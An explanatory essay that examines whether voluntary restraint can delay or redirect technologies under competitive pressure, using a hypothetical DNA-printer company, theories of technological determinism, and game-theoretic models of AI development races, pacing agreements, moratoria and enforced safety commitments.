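# Can voluntary restraint redirect technology development under competitive investment pressure?

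## The question and the argument that restraint changes nothing

Voluntary restraint in technology means choosing to delay, limit, redirect or not build a technology that one could profitably pursue, when no law requires it. Firms, laboratories, investors and governments can all practise it. Many of them say they would if they could be sure that a rival would not pursue the technology instead. Whether this fear is justified is an old question about technology in general, which sociologists, philosophers, economists and engineers have all addressed.

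Suppose a small biotechnology company has designed a benchtop machine for printing long strands of DNA. University laboratories would pay well for it, but the company's scientists worry that a customer could use it to assemble a dangerous virus, and the directors consider shelving the design. They know that a competitor employs people with the same training, buys from the same suppliers and has just raised money from the same investors. If they shelve the machine, they expect the competitor to sell one within a year, perhaps with fewer safeguards. So they build it, and the competitor's directors build theirs for the same reason.

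The company is invented, but fear of a rival has driven real programmes. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientific work on the first atomic bomb in the United States, feared that Nazi Germany might obtain the weapon. The computer scientist Bill Joy, writing in Wired (2000), points out that the work continued after Germany surrendered. He thinks the most likely reason was momentum, since the first test was close. A programme that starts from fear of a rival may continue for other reasons, so developers who cite a competitor may be wrong about why they are carrying on.

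### What restraint could achieve

A technology's trajectory means which version people build, how fast they build it, and for what use. For the DNA printer, the trajectory includes whether the machine checks each order against a list of dangerous sequences, whether it reaches the market next year or in ten years, and whether anyone can buy it or only licensed hospitals can.

Restraint could delay a technology, redirect it so that a different version is built or the same one goes to different users, or prevent it from ever being built. People who argue about restraint often switch between these outcomes, which causes much of the disagreement. A company that shelves its DNA printer probably won't stop others from building one, but it may delay them by a year. That delay is valuable if a year is long enough to agree on a screening standard, but it has little value if nobody uses the time.

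The delay one developer can cause by stopping depends on its position. The frontier is the most advanced capability any developer has reached, and the lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. If the leader stops and the followers continue at the same speed, the frontier stands still for roughly the length of the lead. A third-place developer that stops may not delay the frontier at all.

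Restraint also differs in who takes part. It is unilateral when a developer holds back alone, conditional when a developer holds back only if others do, and collective when developers agree to hold back together. A moratorium is an agreed stop to an activity, either for a fixed time or until a stated condition is met. Developers can also show restraint without stopping. Instead of racing, which means developing at full speed, they can pace their work, which means developing no faster than safety work can keep up with.

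Competitive investment pressure works against all of this. It is the loss of capital, customers, staff or market value that an actor expects if it moves more slowly than its rivals. The actor can be mistaken about this. The directors of the DNA company have not lost any investors, but they believe they would if the company moved more slowly.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that restraint changes nothing, which one can call the futility argument, runs as follows.

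1. The technology is valuable to whoever has it.
2. Others can build it.
3. Capital, customers and talent move to whoever builds it.
4. So abstaining changes only who builds it.

Replacement occurs when a rival does what the restrained actor declined to do. Leakage is the share of the restrained activity that replacement restores. Suppose the DNA company gives up sales of 100 machines a year and its rivals' sales rise by 80. If the rivals' sales would otherwise have stayed flat, leakage is 80% and 20 fewer machines are sold each year. If their sales would have grown by 50 anyway, only 30 of the 80 are replacement and leakage is 30%. The futility argument amounts to the claim that leakage is 100% and that replacement causes no delay and no change in the product.

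Some people make the stronger argument that restraint makes matters worse, because developers who delay leave the technology to less scrupulous ones. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, reports this argument in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). It assumes that the rivals are less careful, which developers are poorly placed to judge because each has an interest in thinking itself the responsible one.

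The claim that the technology is valuable may be wrong because the technology costs more than it earns, duplicates something cheaper, or endangers its owner. Joy's example of the last is the American decision to abandon biological weapons without preconditions. As he tells it, the United States realised that such weapons would take enormous effort to create but very little to copy, so its own research would end up arming rogue states and terrorists. The nearest equivalent for a firm is a product that brings lawsuits or ruins the reputation of everything else the firm sells. The timing of profits also matters. According to Maas's Verfassungsblog essay, one condition that seems to have favoured unilateral restraint in the past is a long development path with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way. He finds this condition weaker or absent in AI.

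Whether others can build the technology depends on what building it requires. If one actor controls a patent, a rare material or a skill that nobody has written down, its refusal may be decisive for years. Joy was pessimistic about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because anyone can copy an idea, whereas uranium has to be mined and refined. The premise that others can build the printer is true even if a rival would need ten years, but restraint could then still delay the printer by ten years. A company that uses the premise to justify building the printer may also make the premise true, because a rival that would never have started may start once the company has shown that the printer works and sells.

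Capital, customers and talent do not always go to the company that builds the technology. Some employees leave firms whose products alarm them, some customers pay for caution, and a firm with comfortable profits can forgo a product line and survive. If courts make the builder pay for the harm, investors may prefer the company that chose not to build. The strength of these effects varies by industry.

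Even granting all of this, restraint changes nothing only if the rival also builds the same version, at the same time, for the same use, and the abstaining company's example influences nobody. A competitor looking for an excuse to stop might do so, or a legislator might take the refusal as a reason to act. The futility argument is strongest against unilateral restraint and weaker against agreements. Sceptics of collective restraint usually argue instead, as Maas also records, that states and companies find it hard to negotiate, monitor and enforce bans on technologies that move fast and have both civil and military uses.

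### Where the argument comes from

The oldest source of the argument that restraint changes nothing is technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul presented a sweeping version in *The Technological Society* (1954). He used the word "technique" for every method that people adopt for its efficiency, in administration and advertising as much as in engineering. Ellul held that once one method is measurably more efficient than the others, it displaces them and nobody really chooses anymore. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner examined the long history of the idea that technology has slipped out of human control. He put more weight on human negligence, and argued that societies drift into large technical systems without deciding on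 them, then adjust their goals to suit those systems. Winner later warned against the opposite error, too. He wrote that scholars who trace every machine to the interests of the people behind it end up implying that technical things do not matter at all.

Neither Ellul nor Winner offers much of a testable mechanism. The political scientist Allan Dafoe supplied one in "On Technological Determinism" (2015), which he called military–economic adaptationism. In his account, societies compete economically and militarily. Those that adopt powerful technologies grow richer and stronger, and those that decline them lose ground until they imitate their rivals or fall under their power. Competition can select technologies this way without technology having a will of its own. Dafoe also argued that determinists and their critics can both be right, depending mainly on the scale they examine. An engineer's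 notebook or the minutes of a board meeting record many choices, but far fewer of those choices may have a visible effect across whole states over centuries.

Dafoe's mechanism has two limits that matter for restraint. It favours technologies that confer power over competitors, and a product can be very profitable without doing that. It also works slowly, so a firm can accept everything Dafoe says about the long run and still have a real choice about the next five years.

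Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) extends the argument from states to anyone in a competition. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gives the example of a garment maker who would like to pay his workers more but would have to raise his prices, and would then lose customers to cheaper rivals. Many of those rivals may have the same wish. Alexander describes a general pattern in which competitors get a chance to gain an edge by giving up something they value. Those who take the chance prosper, and the rest follow or disappear. The survivors end up in about the same competitive position as before, but without what they gave up, and all of them may dislike the result. He adds that new technology keeps creating such chances.

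Alexander also asked why the world is not already much worse, and his answers show where the futility argument is weak. Spare resources let people act on values that give them no competitive advantage. Physical limits stop some contests early. Firms often have to please the people they depend on, so a coffee plantation cannot let quality fall too far without losing its buyers. That protection fails when the buyers cannot see the harm, as with a pesticide that raises the yield and slowly sickens them. People also coordinate through laws, guilds, professional codes and social disapproval. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that he is still too pessimistic, because he seems to assume that people are 100% selfish, and that reducing this to 95% would be enough for a much happier outcome. How much that 5% achieves must depend on the contest, and it may be very little where one defector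 can take the whole market.

The trap Alexander describes is a failure to coordinate, so an enforceable agreement would end it. His essay therefore supports the view that restraint is hard for anyone acting alone, but it gives no reason to think coordinated restraint is useless.

### The completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) calls the long-run version of the argument the Technological Completion Conjecture. It holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

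He gives two reasons to expect this. Researchers may reach a neglected capability by an indirect route, or general advances in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. If the DNA company and all its current rivals gave up on printers, chemists working on something else would eventually make a printer easy enough for a student to build.

Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might never develop a technology that is the only way to get some important capability, even though they could develop it and research in general continues. A successful permanent ban would produce the second case. Bostrom also notes that one can find the conjecture broadly plausible without believing it strictly true, and then look for exceptions.

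In the proviso, "effectively cease" refers to scientific and technological effort as a whole, so a moratorium on one technology does not meet it. Read strictly, the conjecture rules out permanently preventing any important capability while science continues, but very little else. It sets no date, so a delay of two centuries is consistent with it. It concerns capabilities, and the same capability can come from a safer or a more dangerous technology. Bostrom leaves open the order in which technologies arrive and the laws and customs that meet them, and he says that a society may have a capability and never use it. He even allows that the Industrial Revolution might not have happened in a re-run of history. The conjecture therefore does not support an investor who cites inevitability as a reason to fund a project this year.

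Such an investor is acting on a progress narrative, a shared story that people base decisions on, in which technical advance is coming, beneficial or unavoidable. (Bostrom avoids the word "progress" because more capability does not necessarily make anything better.) These stories bear directly on the futility argument because believing them can make them true. If every company believes that its rivals will certainly build the printer, every company builds it, and the belief comes true even if it was unfounded at the start.

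### The case that restraint can work

Joy's essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", is the best-known call to stop. Joy, then chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, proposed what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He rejected two other responses to self-replicating machines and engineered organisms. Leaving Earth would abandon most people to the danger and might carry it along. Defensive shields would take too long and would be about as dangerous as the threat.

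Joy accepted much of the futility argument. He wrote that corporations were developing these technologies for profit under global competition, and that a race is very hard to end once it begins. But he denied that competition puts the matter beyond human choice. He proposed a collective remedy and acknowledged that it would require inspections like those needed for biological weapons, on an unprecedented scale and inside companies that depend on trade secrets. It would also require scientists willing to report their employers. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply from the same spring, dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic. The biological weapons precedent does not settle the matter in Joy's favour, because it concerns a government giving up weapons it had come to see as a danger to itself, whereas a company would have to give up products that its customers are ordering.

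Maas defends restraint with a list of cases, from cancelled nuclear programmes to an abandoned Soviet computer network. He argues that people underestimate how often restraint has occurred because they remember dangerous new weapons better than weapons nobody built. A related essay, *No True Scotland*, draws on premodern societies to argue that there are more viable technological paths than people assume. The bias Maas describes is real, but it doesn't tell us how many cases of restraint have been overlooked. He also concedes that in some of his cases the people in charge simply thought the technology unworkable or too expensive, so those cases don't show whether people can hold back from a technology they are tempted to build.

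A more modest proposal is differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones instead of slowing everything. Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002, and it fits his completion conjecture well, because even if every important capability eventually arrives, people can still influence the order. In the DNA case, a company that cannot stop the printer could fund screening software and give the software away to competitors. This would achieve something even if leakage from its own abstention were complete. But it is hard to know which technologies are protective, and Joy's objection to shields applies here. He cites the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who expected work on a total missile defence to produce weapons worse than the missiles as a by-product.

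David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a dilemma about when to control a technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, when people could still control it, they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Part of the reason is lock-in, which means that early adoption has made one technology hard to displace, even by a better one. Competitive pressure makes both problems worse. A firm that wants to hold back early has no proof of harm to show its investors. If it waits for that proof, its factories, customers and shareholders may already depend on the product.

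Collingridge proposed remedies rather than concluding that control is hopeless. The remedies Genus and Stirling list include keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate error, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones, so that people can correct a mistake at little expense. These measures redirect development, and a developer can adopt some of them without giving up the product.

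Technologies have since proved easier to control than the starkest form of the dilemma would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, finds that industrial democracies have had remarkable success in limiting many environmental and safety risks. In some cases the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar, as with exhaust fumes. In others, such as civil aviation, engineers and operators built precaution into equipment and routine. Control has been less successful where the mechanism of harm was new, where the harm depended heavily on how people reacted to the technology, or where the technology was a diffuse and loosely defined set of capabilities. The DNA printer resembles both the easier and the harder cases, because the virus is a familiar danger but the printer's range of uses is very open-ended. Much of the success the article describes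 came through regulation, so it is better evidence that societies can steer technologies than that companies will do so unprompted.

### What the evidence can settle

Mathematical models can show whether the conclusion follows from the premises and which assumptions it depends on most, but they cannot show that the premises hold in any actual industry. Laboratory experiments test how people behave when holding back requires giving something up, with small stakes and simple rules. Statistical studies can measure whether money and talent follow the builder, and sometimes how large leakage is, but only for activities that somebody has counted. Historical cases can prove that restraint has occurred, but they are weaker evidence of why, and a programme cancelled in one country may have made no difference to how the technology developed worldwide. Studies of expectations provide evidence on whether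 people believe that a rival will build, which is a separate question from whether the rival would. The record of AI developers shows what firms do under strong competitive pressure, in a single industry over a few years. Estimates of what a given delay would achieve are only as good as their assumptions about leads, leakage and how people would use the time.

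## Mathematical models of racing and holding back

The futility argument depends on the competitor selling a printer within a year whatever the DNA company does. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, allows for the competitor responding to the company's choice. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. If it is an equilibrium for both companies to race, the directors are right that stopping alone would cost them money. But the same game may also have an equilibrium in which both companies hold back.

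### A race with a single decision

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled several teams that each want to be first to build a powerful AI. They noted that the model also fits other technologies where finishing first brings a large advantage. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its project succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster.

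A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins and succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with dropping precautions. If µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains one point in a contest where skill can differ by ten. If µ is 0.5, dropping precautions can outweigh any difference in skill.

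Suppose every team knows every capability, the leader is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up, and e is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could overtake it with a level just under 0.2, which would give the runner-up almost a 20% chance of success instead of none. So the leader lowers its safety level to 0.3. The runner-up could then win only by abandoning every precaution, and would gain nothing by doing so. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6, because the runner-up minds losing less.

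If no team knows any capability, including its own, each weighs a slightly better chance of winning against a slightly higher chance of ruining its own victory. With n teams the two balance at a safety level of µ/(en), again up to a maximum of 1. In the intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability. When µ is 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

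| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger or leaves it at zero, and in this table more teams always increase it. But more teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. The winner of a large field is then likely to be very capable, and such a team has little reason to cut corners. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

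Enmity covers a team's financial loss when somebody else wins, as well as hatred. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used this to study a pledge by developers to give away a large share of any enormous profits. If the winner must donate part of the prize to causes that the losers also value, the losers are less badly off. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 pledge half the prize to causes that each values at 60% of a win of its own. Their effective enmity falls to 0.625, and with full information and a µ of 2 the risk of disaster falls from 42% to 28%. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm gives anything up by signing first. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner this rich might be able to escape its promise.

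Teams in the Armstrong model decide only once, so they cannot make promises, check whether rivals keep theirs, or respond if they don't. Even so, the leader takes every precaution if its lead is at least e, because no rival would then gain by overtaking it. The model therefore doesn't support the claim that competition leaves a developer with a large lead no room for caution.

### Two firms that respond to each other

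A firm that can see what its rival is doing can hold back on condition that the rival does too. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms. Each chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety advances at a constant rate g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

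There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the safety line. Above the line, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the hazard, roughly the chance of a disaster per year, stays constant or rises as the frontier moves further ahead. After a pause begins, existing capability remains dangerous until safety catches up.

A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate exp(αA − βB). β is smaller than α, so a firm's own progress raises its profit more than equal progress by its rival lowers it. If both firms advance at the same speed, their profits grow at a rate of α − β times that speed. The firms discount future profits at a rate r, so a higher r means less patience.

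Fudenberg and Koh compare two profiles. In the racing profile, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing profile, tied firms race up to the safety line and then advance along it at speed g. If they are a little above the line, they pause until safety catches up, but if they are too far above it, they race because the wait isn't worthwhile. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up. The leader may slow down to let it catch up, keep racing for a while, or keep racing forever, whichever benefits the leader most.

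In one example, r is 0.10, α − β is 0.05 and g is 0.5, all per year, and the hazard is the same everywhere above the safety line. If two tied firms on the line pace together, their profits grow at 0.025 a year with no risk, and each firm's future profits are worth 1/(0.10 − 0.025), or 13.3 times its current annual profit. If both race, profits grow at 0.05 a year until disaster ends them, and each firm's future profits are worth 1/(0.05 + hazard) times its current annual profit. The two values are equal at a hazard of 0.025, or 2.5% a year.

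Above that hazard both firms would do better by pacing together, but racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard passes a higher cutoff. In Fudenberg and Koh's theorems, pacing becomes an equilibrium at a hazard of (1 − g)(α − β), which is the 2.5% just calculated, and racing stops being one only above (1 − g)α. If α is 0.08 and β is 0.03, this higher cutoff is 4% a year.

| Hazard per year | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | Profiles in equilibrium |
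|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 13.3 | 10% | Racing |
| 2% | 14.3 | 13.3 | 18% | Racing |
| 2.5% | 13.3 | 13.3 | 22% | Both |
| 3% | 12.5 | 13.3 | 26% | Both |
| 5% | 10.0 | 13.3 | 39% | Pacing |

The cutoffs differ because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. When both firms go from full speed to half speed, each loses some growth from its own progress but gains some because its rival is also slower, for a net loss of 2.5 percentage points of profit growth a year. A leader that slows while its rival keeps racing loses 4 points, because the rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer joint pacing, but neither wants to slow down if it expects the other to race regardless. The width of this range is (1 − g)β, so it is widest where one firm's progress most harms the other's business.

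Below the lower cutoff, no promise can keep the firms pacing permanently. Whatever its rival does, a firm that races faces no more risk than it would if both raced, and earns at least as much, so it will race when racing is worth more than pacing. The futility argument is strongest here, but it holds because the firms themselves expect to profit more from racing, even after allowing for disaster. If a firm in this region cares only about profit, it is mistaken or insincere when it says it would pace if its rivals did.

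Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the safety line gains by slowing for a while, even against a rival that never slows. It avoids the hazard until the rival catches up, which is worth more to it than the lead it gives up. A tied firm cannot avoid the hazard this way, because its rival would advance the frontier anyway. So in this model, unilateral restraint reduces risk only while the firm is ahead, unless the rival responds by slowing too.

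The sacrifice can be small even inside the trap. In one numerical example from Fudenberg and Koh, where the risk rises with distance above the safety line, a firm with a small lead can pace until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival always races, the leader races at once, because doing so is worth 1.5% more than pacing first (0.3448 against 0.3396 per unit of current profit).

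Whether firms pause also depends on their starting position. In the worked example with a hazard of 3%, tied firms that are already above the safety line will pause if safety can catch up within about 1.2 years. If it would take longer, they do better to keep racing, because the lost profits and the risk during the pause outweigh the benefit of being safe afterwards. Firms that agree to pace only after a long race may therefore find that the agreement is no longer in their interest.

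Faster safety work makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 2.5% to 1% and from 4% to 1.6%. Firms that pace can then develop almost as fast as firms that race, so they have less to gain from breaking away. This gives differential technology development a second benefit, because protective research also makes it easier for competitors to hold back. However, if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the line, and rises slowly enough, racing remains an equilibrium however close g comes to 1. Patience also helps pacing if the hazard grows with distance, since patient firms give more weight to the larger dangers late in a race.

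### Threats and the limit on danger

Fudenberg and Koh also let firms respond to past conduct, not just to current capabilities and the current safety line. For example, a firm might pace until its rival races, then race forever. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat sustains permanent pacing exactly when both firms value pacing at least as highly as racing. Threats therefore leave the lower cutoff unchanged and cannot make firms pace when they would do better by both racing.

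When firms can base their choices on past behavior, they can also cooperate in ways that raise their profits without making anyone safe. Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which two firms that are patient enough relative to the growth in their profits take turns at risky development, and both earn more than they would by pacing.

A game with so many possible threats and responses can have a great many equilibria, and outsiders cannot know which one the firms will end up in. Fudenberg and Koh therefore calculate a limit on the danger that holds in all of them. A firm can always secure the value of racing by choosing to race. If it pauses instead, it can count on more than that, because its rival would also lose its profits in a disaster and so has reason to be careful. Both firms know this, so each can count on still more at an earlier point. Repeating the argument gives a minimum value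 that each firm must receive in every equilibrium.

A long spell of high risk would push the firms' average profits below that minimum, so no equilibrium can contain one. This puts a ceiling on the probability of disaster by any given date. The result requires that r be greater than α and g greater than one half, conditions that the worked example narrowly fails to meet. The ceiling is also useful only where firms can secure more than the racing value. Fudenberg and Koh show that when risk is low and firms discount the future heavily enough, perpetual racing is the only outcome.

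### Hidden capabilities and the value of information

A conditional promise depends on noticing when somebody breaks it. AI companies often have more capable models internally than the ones they sell, and Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag between development and release. During the lag, the rival cannot see the firm's progress, and the progress produces neither profit nor risk. A firm that secretly races builds a lead equal to the lag multiplied by 1 − g before its rival notices and starts racing, and it keeps that lead afterward.

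The lag matters most between the cutoffs, where pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. The formula in Fudenberg and Koh gives very different limits for similar hazards. In the worked example, pacing survives a lag of up to about five years when the hazard is 3%, but only about eleven months when it is 2.6%. The example assumes slow growth, and if every rate were ten times as high, these limits would be a tenth as long. Outside evaluators who work within a company and report on its unreleased systems would shorten the lag, so a firm that wants its rivals to pace may gain by letting evaluators in.

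In a companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop but cannot start again. When firms learn of each other's actions slowly and unreliably, a firm that stops cannot expect its rival to follow in time, and there are equilibria in which both race until disaster is certain. The outcome also depends on how strongly each firm suspects that the other is a type that never stops, whatever the danger. If the suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is intermediate, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria, so the belief that a rival will never stop can be self-fulfilling here too.

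This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found ignorance safest, but the two models concern different kinds of information. In *Racing to the precipice*, teams learn how capable their rivals are just before making their only decision, so they know how much they could gain by cutting precautions. A team that finds a rival close behind does cut them, and no later move could punish it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms learn over time what their rivals have done and can make their own restraint depend on it.

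It is hard to verify restraint without also revealing capabilities. An evaluator who confirms that a company is keeping to an agreed pace may also reveal how far ahead it is. This disclosure is not always dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects, and one is that states compete less when they discover they are far apart. Armstrong and colleagues also found some cases, with low enmity and little role for skill, in which full public information was safer than letting each team know only its own capability. Monitoring therefore carries the most risk when rivals are close and have no agreement to enforce.

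### States that consider a moratorium

States have more at stake than profit. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when self-interest would lead two states to stop developing artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. Each state either races, accepting a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses and takes complete precautions. The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers, which the authors acknowledge are very uncertain. Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence.

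The outcome depends on four quantities. The first is the capability gap between the states. The second is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, when losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything. The third is the ratio of the harm from a loss-of-control catastrophe to the benefit of a safe win, and it can be greater than 1. The fourth is technological uncertainty, which gives the less capable state a chance of winning.

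Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and uncertainty is low, at 0.1 in the model's units. If a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, the only equilibrium is for both to race. If it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses whatever the other does. In between, pausing together and racing together are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. This middle range resembles the one in Fudenberg and Koh's model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment with the same three regions.

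Doubling technological uncertainty to 0.2 lowers the thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Cutting corners is then less likely to decide who wins, so states have less reason to do it. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 has a smaller effect, lowering the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9.

When one state is more capable than the other, their interests differ. With a capability gap of 0.2 and the original settings, Roussel and colleagues' formulas imply that the leader pauses unconditionally once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as a win is good. The laggard also pauses, but only once that ratio reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake. Opponents of unilateral restraint fear this outcome. The leader still prefers to pause here because a leader with a large advantage would probably win anyway, and racing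 would only add to the danger.

Other work suggests that laggards are sometimes more cautious. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can learn to reduce a technology's risks by waiting. In this model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* examines a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of being first are high, whether it can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap between leader and laggard.

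In Roussel and colleagues' model, when both states pause, one of them still wins the contest safely and collects the prize. The model therefore describes slower, fully safe development better than a permanent moratorium, in which neither state would collect anything. A state that expected a moratorium to last would have less reason to join than the model's thresholds imply.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because experts, governments and the public have become more worried about losing control of AI. The paper cites open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. This evidence shows that concern has grown, but not whether any government thinks the cost is above or below 1.6. Roussel and colleagues say that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

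### Promises backed by penalties

A model can include a penalty for breaking a promise, as well as the fear of disaster, as a reason for restraint. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) starts from a race of many rounds, with a large prize for whoever finishes first. In each round, a developer either takes precautions, which take money and time, or skips them and moves faster. A developer that skips precautions and suffers a disaster loses everything it has gained.

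When skipping precautions makes a developer one and a half times as fast, the outcome depends on the chance of disaster. If that chance is above about 78%, developers tend to choose safety without any encouragement. If it is below about 33%, they skip precautions and are better off as a group, because the prize arrives sooner. Between these figures, they would all do better by being safe, but they drift towards skipping precautions.

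A penalty for all unsafe development would help in the middle zone, but it would also suppress fast development in the low-risk zone, where the developers gain from it. A regulator would need to know which zone the industry was in. Collingridge's dilemma suggests that nobody may know this when a technology is new. Han and colleagues therefore let each pair of developers decide whether to promise each other to develop safely, and penalise only those who break the promise. The penalty slows the offending developer down, and the rival or an outside institution can impose it.

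To find out which behaviour would spread, they simulated a population of 100 developers who tend to imitate the most successful ones. Five strategies compete:

- Some developers promise safety and keep the promise, but never punish a cheat.
- Some are always safe without promising anything.
- Some promise safety and then break the promise.
- Some openly refuse to promise and skip precautions.
- Some promise safety, keep to it if their partner promises too, punish a partner who cheats, and skip precautions with anyone who refuses to promise.

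At low risk, developers who openly refuse come to dominate. At moderate risk, conditional restraint with enforcement takes over. At high risk, most developers act safely without any promise. Conditional restraint succeeds at moderate risk because its followers act safely with a willing partner and race against an unwilling one, so a refuser gains no advantage over them.

The result depends on penalties that hurt the cheat much more than they hurt whoever imposes them. When punishment harms the punisher too much or the cheat too little, some cheats survive. The model doesn't specify how a company would slow down a competitor that broke its word. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the competitor's public reputation, and they expect legal contracts to enforce safety agreements. Signing such a contract is voluntary, but enforcement in court goes beyond what most people mean by voluntary restraint.

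### Testing the assumptions

Most of these results are for two players. That may be reasonable for two superpowers, but most industries have more competitors, each of which might refuse. An earlier paper from the same line of work, *To regulate or not* (2019), extends the race to any number of teams, which share the market in proportion to their speed. If unsafe teams are again one and a half times as fast, a team that turns unsafe in a market of two safe teams raises its share from 50% to 60%, a gain of one fifth. In a market of five, its share rises from 20% to 27%, a gain of more than a third. Han and colleagues expect commitments to have qualitatively the same results in larger groups, but they tested agreements only between pairs. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a related finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing an industry among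 more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

The players in Fudenberg and Koh's main model also know the hazard and agree on where the safety line is. Real developers disagree about both. Suppose the true hazard is 3% a year but one firm believes it is 2%. That firm values racing at 14.3 and pacing at 13.3, so it races, and its better-informed rival cannot deter it by threatening to race too. The firms would need shared evidence about the danger before an agreement on speed could hold. Commitments like those Han and colleagues propose do not require a regulator to know the risk, but developers still have to learn from experience which strategy does better. They cannot learn this way if the industry faces a single irreversible disaster.

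The models also differ in whose losses they count. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster matters to firms only because it ends their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any of the wider damage into account. In their worked example, with a hazard of 2% a year, racing is more profitable even though it brings an 18% chance of disaster within ten years. People outside the firms might find that appalling if the disaster were a pandemic. Similarly, Han and colleagues call unsafe development collectively preferable at risks of disaster as high as 33%, because their collective includes only the developers. Roussel and colleagues allow a catastrophe to be worse than any victory is good, but they too count only what each state cares about.

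If each firm in the worked example were liable for about six times its initial annual profit in the event of a disaster, pacing together would replace racing as the better choice for both firms at a hazard of 2%. A firm whose profits had just ended might be unable to pay, so liability would work only if firms had to buy insurance or set money aside in advance.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at the same rate whether the firms race or pause. A company that slows down might move engineers to safety work, which would make pacing more attractive. But some safety research may need access to the most capable systems, so a long pause could slow it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player model of an AI race, also takes the rate of safety learning as given and names investment in safety as a natural extension.

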